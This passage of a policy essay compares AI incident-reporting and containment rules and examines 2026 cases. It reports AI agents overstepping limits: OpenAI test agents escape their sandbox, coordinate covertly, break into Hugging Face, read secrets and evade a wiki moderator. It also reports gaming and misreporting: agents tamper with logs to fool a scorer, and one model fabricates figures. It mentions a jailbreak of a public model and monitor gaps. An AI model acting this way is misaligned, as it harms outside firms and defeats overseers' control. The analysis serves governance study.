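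Whether the law should require reports of near misses is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them to voluntary channels, arguing that a broad duty would bury the serious reports and make companies wary of sharing early warnings. But a near miss has no victim to complain about it, so if the company keeps quiet, outsiders are unlikely to find out. Voluntary reporting of near misses is therefore especially dependent on the company's goodwill.

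### Telling the other firms

A report to officials in Sacramento or Brussels doesn't help the broker lock its accounts. The ten practices do more for the broker because, under them, an organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including firms that were not the final target, and give those firms' responders timelines and transcripts. The practices also include inbound reporting channels, which would give the freight company's IT employee somewhere to call. The National Law Review's summary gives no deadline in hours for the notice.

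Third parties have little else in the practices to work with. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that the document's only named audience is organisations that train or test agents, whereas none of the outside parties caught up in the 2026 incidents was doing either at the time. He also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A firm like the broker can inspect the records of those accounts and tokens itself. His company sells security services to such firms, so he has an interest in the criticism. It still seems fair with regard to preparation, because the practices set out what a laboratory owes the broker but include no guidance on how the broker should prepare.

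Contracts could settle much more between the freight company and the developer. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop, which drew more than 400 people, saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review likewise advise companies to check what their contracts with developers provide on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and compensation. Some contracts may already require kinds of joint action that no public text requires, but outsiders seldom see them. The broker would not be a party to a contract between the freight company and the developer.

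NIST IR 8621, NIST's report on the workshop, creates no duties. It sets out plans to update the agency's main incident-response guide, possibly with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction, as MeriTalk reports. NIST also plans a standing group in which companies and agencies can compare experience.

Legal caution may discourage companies from sharing evidence. The National Law Review's lawyers note that the practices do not address legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. They suggest running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve that protection. A developer that follows this advice may hesitate to send the broker a transcript, because disclosure to an outsider can weaken a privilege claim. On a Friday night, each company would probably wait for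 its lawyers before deciding what to share. To avoid that delay, the two could settle beforehand which raw logs they will always hand over and which analysis they may keep to themselves.

Other arrangements share information more widely. In January 2025, CISA and its partners published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which grew out of tabletop exercises. It describes how companies can voluntarily send CISA information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

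The forum treats such sharing as separate from both reporting and response. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and is meant for learning, whereas a report follows a particular event and usually goes one way. The members' agreement covers information about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It restricts how recipients may use this information, but allows them to use it to strengthen response plans in advance. The freight agent's developer could therefore warn its rivals about a flaw under the agreement and help them prepare for the next incident, but the agreement would not help the broker that night.

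The forum argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. It also says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. It gives no examples or figures, and has an obvious interest in the matter.

### Stopping the agent

The ten practices are unusually firm on containment, calling for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failures of control, monitor outages, and tampering with monitors. An outage can trigger a shutdown without evidence that an agent has misbehaved, so this trigger requires almost no verification. The act-first test would often support such a shutdown during training, because engineers can usually resume a run from a saved copy and K is small. Shutting down a released model that thousands of customers depend on would be harder to justify.

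Shutting down its own agent may not be enough for a developer, because the practices also call for revoking any credentials the agent accessed. If the freight agent had stolen a password from one of the broker's clients, the broker or the client could cancel it, but the developer could not. Containment would then include notifying them promptly, because anyone else who had found the password could use it during a delay of a few hours.

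Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system in certain circumstances. They won't need anyone's consent, which avoids the delay of consulting five parties. But the duty covers only a deployer's own use, so if 500 companies use a model, one could suspend it while the other 499 keep running it.

SB 53 and the Code leave most details of containment to documents that developers write themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It explains that potential incidents can come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and that response teams then investigate and, if necessary, contain them. It also describes a more detailed internal plan but doesn't reproduce it. The published text gives no outside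 organisation a say in containment and sets no test for resuming normal work. The internal plan may provide for both, but a customer couldn't rely on that when writing its own plan.

China has included AI in its general emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and propose measures for preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Planners can use the severity levels to set responses in advance, but someone still has to judge how serious an incident is. Zhang and colleagues find the arrangements for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because current Chinese rules mostly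 target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

Chinese regulators have also acted case by case, without a detailed trigger. In early 2026, many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The regulators seem to have acted quickly because they could give orders to state bodies without needing the users' agreement. No single authority can give such orders to a developer, a freight company and a broker in three different countries.

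### Promises to pause

The AI industry's frontier safety policies closely resemble standing principles. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities and commits to particular safeguards if a model acquires them. Twelve companies had published these policies by December 2025. The trigger is usually a test result rather than an incident, but the policies show how well companies keep burdensome promises made in advance.

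AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their safety commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic accepted the burden of stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In February 2026, however, it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so the promise had become harder to keep, much as Kydland and Prescott's model would predict. Zhang and colleagues take the change as a reason to put such commitments into law. Of the 20 companies that signed a broader set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, eight had not honoured their promise to publish a safety framework.

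Some policies also commit companies to informing governments. Anthropic's provided for telling a US government body when a model needed more than a certain level of security, and Google DeepMind's provides for sharing information with appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical capability. A break-in by a model whose capabilities were already known would not trigger either commitment, because neither is tied to incidents.

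### Going public and restarting

OpenAI has set itself deadlines for public statements. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. Misalignment means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures used access keys it had found exposed online, and when that failed it made up the figures, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

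Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It sets no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

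The framework therefore has no public deadline for the incidents most likely to involve several organisations. Delaying publication can be reasonable, because an early account could reveal a weakness that the harmed firm has not yet repaired, and the firm may want a say in what the public learns about it. These reasons don't apply to a private phone call, so OpenAI could have left the date of the public report open and still promised to call the affected firm within a day.

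The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide which cases to make public. It allows publication before the company has fully solved a problem, which should reduce the temptation to delay disclosure until then. OpenAI wrote at the time that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The ten practices are less specific about timing and call for organisations to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

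The practices cover restarts in far more detail. Besides the technical checks described earlier, an organisation should resume only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and it should record the decision and the risk they accepted. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused it nor make future problems harder to detect. For example, simply penalising whatever the monitor caught might teach the model to avoid the monitor. These rules leave stand-down to the organisation that ran the agent. The broker can expect a notice and a transcript, but no chance to object before the agent restarts.

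### The five decisions compared

In the table below, "open" means that the text leaves the decision to the parties.

| Text, who it covers and its status | Whom to tell | What evidence to share | Containment | Public statement | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' ten practices; organisations that train or test capable agents; voluntary | Affected parties and government agencies, promptly but with no set hours | Timelines and transcripts for affected parties | Operator stops affected runs and pauses similar agents | As early as feasible, where appropriate | Operator verifies containment and its leaders accept the risk |
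| CISA playbook; companies and agencies working with CISA; voluntary | CISA | Details of incidents and vulnerabilities | Open | Open | Open |
| SB 53; developers of the most capable models; in force | State, within 24 hours or 15 days | Incident report | Developer's own framework | Open | Open |
| RAISE Act; large developers; from 1 January 2027 | State, within 72 hours | Incident report | Developer's own framework | Open | Open |
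| EU Code; developers that sign; voluntary route to meeting a binding duty | AI Office, within two days, five days or longer | Incident report | Developer's own framework | Open | Open |
| AI Act, Article 73; providers of high-risk systems; little effect before December 2027 | National authority, within two, ten or 15 days | Incident report, with the system preserved | Authority takes measures within seven days | Open | Open |
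| AI Act, Article 26; deployers of high-risk systems; from December 2027 | Supplier and authority | Open | Deployer suspends its own use | Open | Open |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement; member developers; voluntary | One another, continuously | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework; OpenAI; voluntary | Affected outsiders, with no timetable | Published account of the event, harm and next steps | Open | Six or 12 business days, with no timetable for complex cases | Open |
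| OpenAI's governance framework; OpenAI; written to meet SB 53 and the Code | Authorities, within legal deadlines | Findings relevant to the report | OpenAI's response teams | Open | Open |

All ten texts provide for notifying someone, and four set their own deadlines for notifying an authority. None obliges two companies to contain an incident together. Only the ten practices set conditions for a restart, and those are voluntary and one-sided. The texts therefore support the idea that rules settle notification in advance far more often than joint containment or stand-down. Rules for containment by one party alone are more common, and the EU will make such containment compulsory for deployers of high-risk systems.

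Kaplow's reasoning explains part of the difference. Notices are similar across incidents, so a legislator can set a single deadline for all of them, but a containment duty needs different terms for a training run, a freight agent and a hospital's diagnostic software. Notices also require little of a developer, whereas a promise to suspend a model at a customer's request would give the customer control over part of the developer's business. A less flattering explanation is that regulators wrote the binding texts and asked first for the information they needed.

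The table covers only published texts. If companies have put joint containment terms in private contracts and internal plans, they have agreed on more than the table shows.

### How prepared governments are

A comparison of countries appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, grades 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. There are five grades, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements".

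| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Incident response, emergency coordination, recovery and review | About 10 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |
| Limits on permissions and control of deployment | 5 |

On these figures, more countries have arrangements for responding to incidents than for receiving reports of them. But the response indicator combines emergency plans that cover AI with coordination between agencies, exercises, incident handling and reviews afterwards, and the assessment doesn't count emergency plans separately. A ministry that coordinates well with other ministries could score highly without agreeing anything with a developer. Countries do worst on the indicator for limits on permissions and deployment,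 which is closer to containment because it includes powers to suspend or withdraw a system.

Researchers counted only rules and channels that mention AI or apply specifically to it, so a country gets no credit for a general cybersecurity law that requires companies to report a break-in by an AI agent. The World Internet Conference warns that arrangements may exist that the researchers did not find, and that the results do not extend to other countries. Its sample includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, chosen partly because information about them was available.

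The comparison therefore gives little information about what companies have agreed with one another, but it shows a weakness in relying on national authorities to bring them together. If the freight company, the developer and the broker were in three different countries, their governments would need a way to pass on a warning and some practice in using it. Only seven of the 24 countries assessed have relatively stable arrangements for that.

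## The joint incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure framework and the US agencies' ten practices both came too late for the main incidents of 2026. In June and July, the companies involved had to rely on their internal procedures, a few reporting laws and whatever they could agree on at the time.

### OpenAI's warnings before the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Until the agents reached other companies' systems, only OpenAI could see or stop them.

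OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorised internet access. The board consisted of notes that agents working on separate tasks left each other on an internal server. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning of the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

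The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its files and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the server incident did not know that the agents had been communicating, or did not see why it mattered, although one of their teams had noticed the communication almost six weeks earlier.

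On 6 July, OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker is routine in the industry, and OpenAI did it in a day. Its rules for passing on news of agents cooperating without permission were evidently less clear, because the changes it has since announced include clearer ones.

### Two investigations of one incident

The agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, the earliest on 9 July, in a technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company detected the break-in with the help of its own AI tools and contained it without knowing who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face had by then closed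 the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

Other developers' safeguards slowed the investigation. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident. A developer could also approve likely responders in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its less restricted models only after the two companies had discovered what had happened.

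On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual use of credentials on its research systems. They began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

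OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July but took longer to shut down all the models involved. On 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work involving that family of research models. It stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It was still tracing other affected parties. In an update dated 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to keep notifying the services' owners.

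### Which delays a standing principle would have shortened

| Interval | Length | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting of the message board to the server incident on 5 July | Almost six weeks | Leaders did not know about the board or see its significance |
| Alert on 27 June to shutdown of the server | Eight days | Staff judged that the run could continue |
| Start of the break-in on 11 July to OpenAI's alert | Eight days | OpenAI's best monitors were not running on these tests |
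| Hugging Face's disclosure to the matching of credentials | Four days | The companies had not compared their evidence |
| Alert on 19 July to the first shutdowns | Five and a half hours | Staff investigated before acting |
| Matching of credentials to OpenAI's disclosure | One day | Little delay |

A containment rule would have changed OpenAI's response most clearly on 27 June. The staff knew that the activity was real and roughly where it came from, so the p of the act-first test was close to 1, but they underestimated h, the harm the activity could do. K is small for an evaluation, so following a trigger based on the agents' behaviour, such as scanning a network or contacting other runs, would have sacrificed little. It would also have left less to the judgment of whoever was on call that weekend.

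It is less clear that stopping the run would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI shut the server down on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet three days later. If it had made the same quick repair in June, the break-in might have come a week earlier. The shutdown would also have needed a condition for restarting, such as an explanation of why the agents were cooperating. Such a condition only helps if the people approving the restart know about the cooperation.

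The main failure in the eight days from 11 July was not noticing the incident. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even so, requiring a monitor for every such test might have helped more than any rule about responding to alerts. OpenAI now requires one whenever it trains or evaluates models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

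A duty to consult might have helped between 17 and 20 July. The companies were already in contact, and each held part of the evidence. If they had agreed beforehand to compare account names, server names and stolen credentials after any serious break-in, they might have found the match up to three days sooner. That assumes Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server in its records and that OpenAI knew what to look for. An earlier match would have come too late to protect Hugging Face's data, but OpenAI could have cut short the agents' attack on its own systems, which lasted from 13 to 19 July.

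The five and a half hours on 19 July were also damaging. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. Here the staff had an alert and the power to act on it, so a rule to pause first could have changed the outcome.

### OpenAI's new triggers

OpenAI has since written, or promised to write, several such rules. Its planned escalation triggers include attempts by a model to get around its boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and breaches of another organisation's security controls. Each level of severity will have its own response. During training, separate thresholds will determine whether OpenAI contains the model immediately, corrects the problem during the run or leaves the correction until the next run.

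OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The on-call staff in June could advise against stopping the run, but the company has not explained who had the authority to decide.

For the most severe alerts, responders must now provisionally pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. If staff had received a page at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have had to pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. They would also have had to pause on 27 June, since they already knew the activity was real.

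Both of those results depend on OpenAI having rated the alerts as severe. It might well have rated network scanning low, since the agent was being tested on attacking software. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut systems down automatically, which would remove the 30 minutes but make the rating even more important.

Neither the published plan nor OpenAI's governance framework gives outside companies a say in stopping or restarting a run. OpenAI will coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate". By late August, OpenAI was resuming some research under tighter controls, while its largest planned training run remained on hold. It made those decisions under its own governance procedures.

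### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's four categories of critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois define in the same way. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage. Those three do not apply because the break-in caused no known injury and only limited financial loss.

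An incident falls into the fourth category only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe by doing so. Arnold and Llerena thought that deception was arguable, because the agents could simply have been using every available means to finish a task. They considered the evaluation condition arguably met, since OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack software in a controlled setting, not whether they would attack a real company. They found the catastrophic risk condition hardest to satisfy, because almost any improvement in a model's capabilities increases that risk to some extent.

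The case for deception has become stronger since they wrote in July. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, later found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agents were trying to convince the test's automated scorer that they had found the answers legitimately, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A court would still have to decide whether deceiving a scorer counts as subverting the developer's controls. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", which might help a prosecutor argue that it demonstrated increased risk, although the law's standard concerns mass injury or enormous damage.

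Arnold and Llerena object that the law obliges a company to report only once it knows the answers that a report is meant to help find. They suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over. Like Gomez and colleagues, they would have companies report a model that is stolen or escapes control without waiting for harm.

A broader law would probably not have led OpenAI to announce earlier, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, well within SB 53's 15 days. The EU Code's five-day limit starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, as The Next Web notes. If it applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July. A broader law could, however, have secured more information, because the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. The Next Web also reports that California's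 attorney general was investigating and that 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence.

### The German wiki

OpenAI handled another incident very differently. In May, its agents began exchanging messages on DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming site that anyone can edit. Willison dates their first posts to 24 May. On 2 June, a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. They stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, and returned briefly at the start of July.

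The moderator could delete pages, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. The public learned of OpenAI's role on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts, from Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that some employees had wanted to investigate closely but met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

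OpenAI's explanation was that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which companies have established procedures, and the wiki as misalignment, for which it said the industry had no clear reporting standard. This explanation has some merit, since the wiki was open to anyone and the known harm was mainly clutter and a moderator's wasted time. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to expand its disclosure practices, and its new reporting framework followed 11 days later.

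Others were less willing to excuse the silence. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). The Business Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them publicly.

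How OpenAI classified the incident largely determined how it responded. A trigger based on something observable, such as an agent writing to an outside site without permission, would have avoided the argument over whether this was a security incident. The required action could have been as simple as an email to the site's owner, which would have let the moderator know whom to ask to stop the edits. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to notice what the agents were doing. If OpenAI did shut them down on 22 June, someone may have noticed then, though Reuters reported that the company's officials learned of the incident over a month later.

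### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nobody has publicly documented any harm from the supposed weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5, so it was at most a near miss. But several organisations again held different parts of the evidence and different powers to act. Amazon had found the weakness, Anthropic could withdraw the model, and the US government could force it to.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations working on cybersecurity. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon reported this to administration officials on 11 June, and at least five other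 companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

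The government had serious reasons to act quickly. The warning came from a company that had invested heavily in Anthropic and so stood to lose from a shutdown. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the source as a highly credible partner that both sides trusted. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Semafor's reporting that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If the jailbreak had given a hostile group even part of that ability, each hour of delay could have allowed serious harm.

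The administration also says that it tried milder measures first. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Sacks, it asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, a privacy association. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials did not regard other models as comparable threats, so they did not think they were setting a standard that would stop every release. Sacks wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had fixed it. He denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company over military uses of its models.

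In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but thought the evidence was far too weak for such a drastic measure. The order had given no details of the threat, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US and UK governments and others, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. It argued that perfect resistance is probably impossible, so a general policy of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

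Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's findings, which involved questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had about China, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

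Both sides accepted that the jailbreak existed, but they disagreed about how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to weaker models, and published the results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the same exploit. These were Anthropic's own tests, but the company also reported that researchers at the US Commerce Department's testing centre considered its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so a fix was possible, as government officials had maintained.

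A provisional action might have suited both sides better. The government could have suspended the model for, say, three days while its own testers ran the comparison, then lifted the order unless they found a serious gain in capability. Even that would have required fairly strong evidence, because K was high. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and some developers had automated work stop halfway through, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic* (2026). An existing system for restricting access by country or customer could have reduced the disruption, but it might not have satisfied this order, which also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

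### The terms for lifting the order

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US companies and agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other terms, to detect and address security risks proactively.

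Anthropic also published four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with testing. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, devote people and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

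Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. If the two sides had agreed on a scale before 12 June, they could at least have argued about a score that day instead of about whether the problem was serious.

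Anthropic proposes to start deploying protective measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead requires action when staff cannot rule out a real problem in time. The difference is partly reasonable, since K is higher for a public model than for a test. But if confirmation took two weeks, roughly as long as the argument over Fable 5, Anthropic's rule would provide little protection in the meantime.

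Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable was one of the models that refused to help Hugging Face with its investigation in July. The published accounts do not show whether the new filter caused that refusal, but containment measures from one incident could plausibly hinder the response to the next.

Capacity reports that by the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified process for reviewing new models. An executive order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary review. Fortune (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Anthropic was also working with the government on a policy for handling similar situations in future. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,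 notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the risk of another sudden order could have disrupted those plans. A codified process would benefit both companies by making it easier to know in advance what might lead the government to block a product, but it could also prevent officials from acting quickly on a threat that the rules had not anticipated.

### A public body as the source

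On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident that originated in its own tests. An agreement that assigns duties only to developers and deployers would not cover such an incident. If the agreement also required the institute to inform the authorities, the institute would probably need to report to another government body. The October US practices are better suited to such incidents because they also cover testers, but they come from another country's agencies.

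### Relying on the parties' accounts

Most of what is publicly known about these responses comes from the organisations involved. Forlini reports that OpenAI arranged an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The period they examined falls between the decision of 27 June and OpenAI's alert on 19 July, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own timeline for both events.

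Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, and its records support the dates of the break-in. However, the two companies' first accounts differed materially on how the attackers got in, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. Each had seen only part of the incident, so neither was necessarily misleading anyone. Much of the evidence about the dispute over Fable 5 comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, and the government has not published whatever it knew about use by a Chinese group.

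This evidence is partial, but it shows that staff noticed the warning signs and let a test continue, and that two companies investigated the same break-in for days without realising it. In the dispute over Fable 5, hours of consultation produced no agreement, yet the government had the model offline within about a day of Amazon's call. Case-by-case decisions can therefore be fast when one party has the power to compel another.

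These cases are not enough to tell how often any of this happens or whether standing principles would have worked better overall. In hindsight, the network scanning on 27 June seems like a clear reason to stop, but nobody has published how many similar alerts OpenAI received that month and safely ignored. The sample is also skewed towards failures. If a rule had stopped the agents on 27 June, Hugging Face would have had nothing to disclose, and the episode might never have become public.

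## Military alliances and warning systems

The joint AI incidents of 2026 span only a few months, but NATO's members have been working out what they owe one another in an emergency since 1949. During the Cold War, the US armed forces also had to judge within minutes whether a warning of nuclear attack was real. Both NATO and the US armed forces had to decide in advance who could act before everyone had been consulted and the facts were certain.

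### A duty to talk and a duty to help

Under Article 4 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, members consult whenever any of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is under threat. The government that raises the concern does not have to prove the threat first. The article sets no deadline, but Article 9 creates a council that must be able to meet promptly at any time, and every member keeps a permanent delegation in Brussels. Article 4 does not specify what the talks should produce.

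Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each must then assist the victim at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Members must help but can choose how, so one could meet the obligation by sending an armoured division and another by sending a field hospital. Under Article 11, members also carry out the treaty according to their own constitutions, so parliaments keep whatever say they have over going to war.

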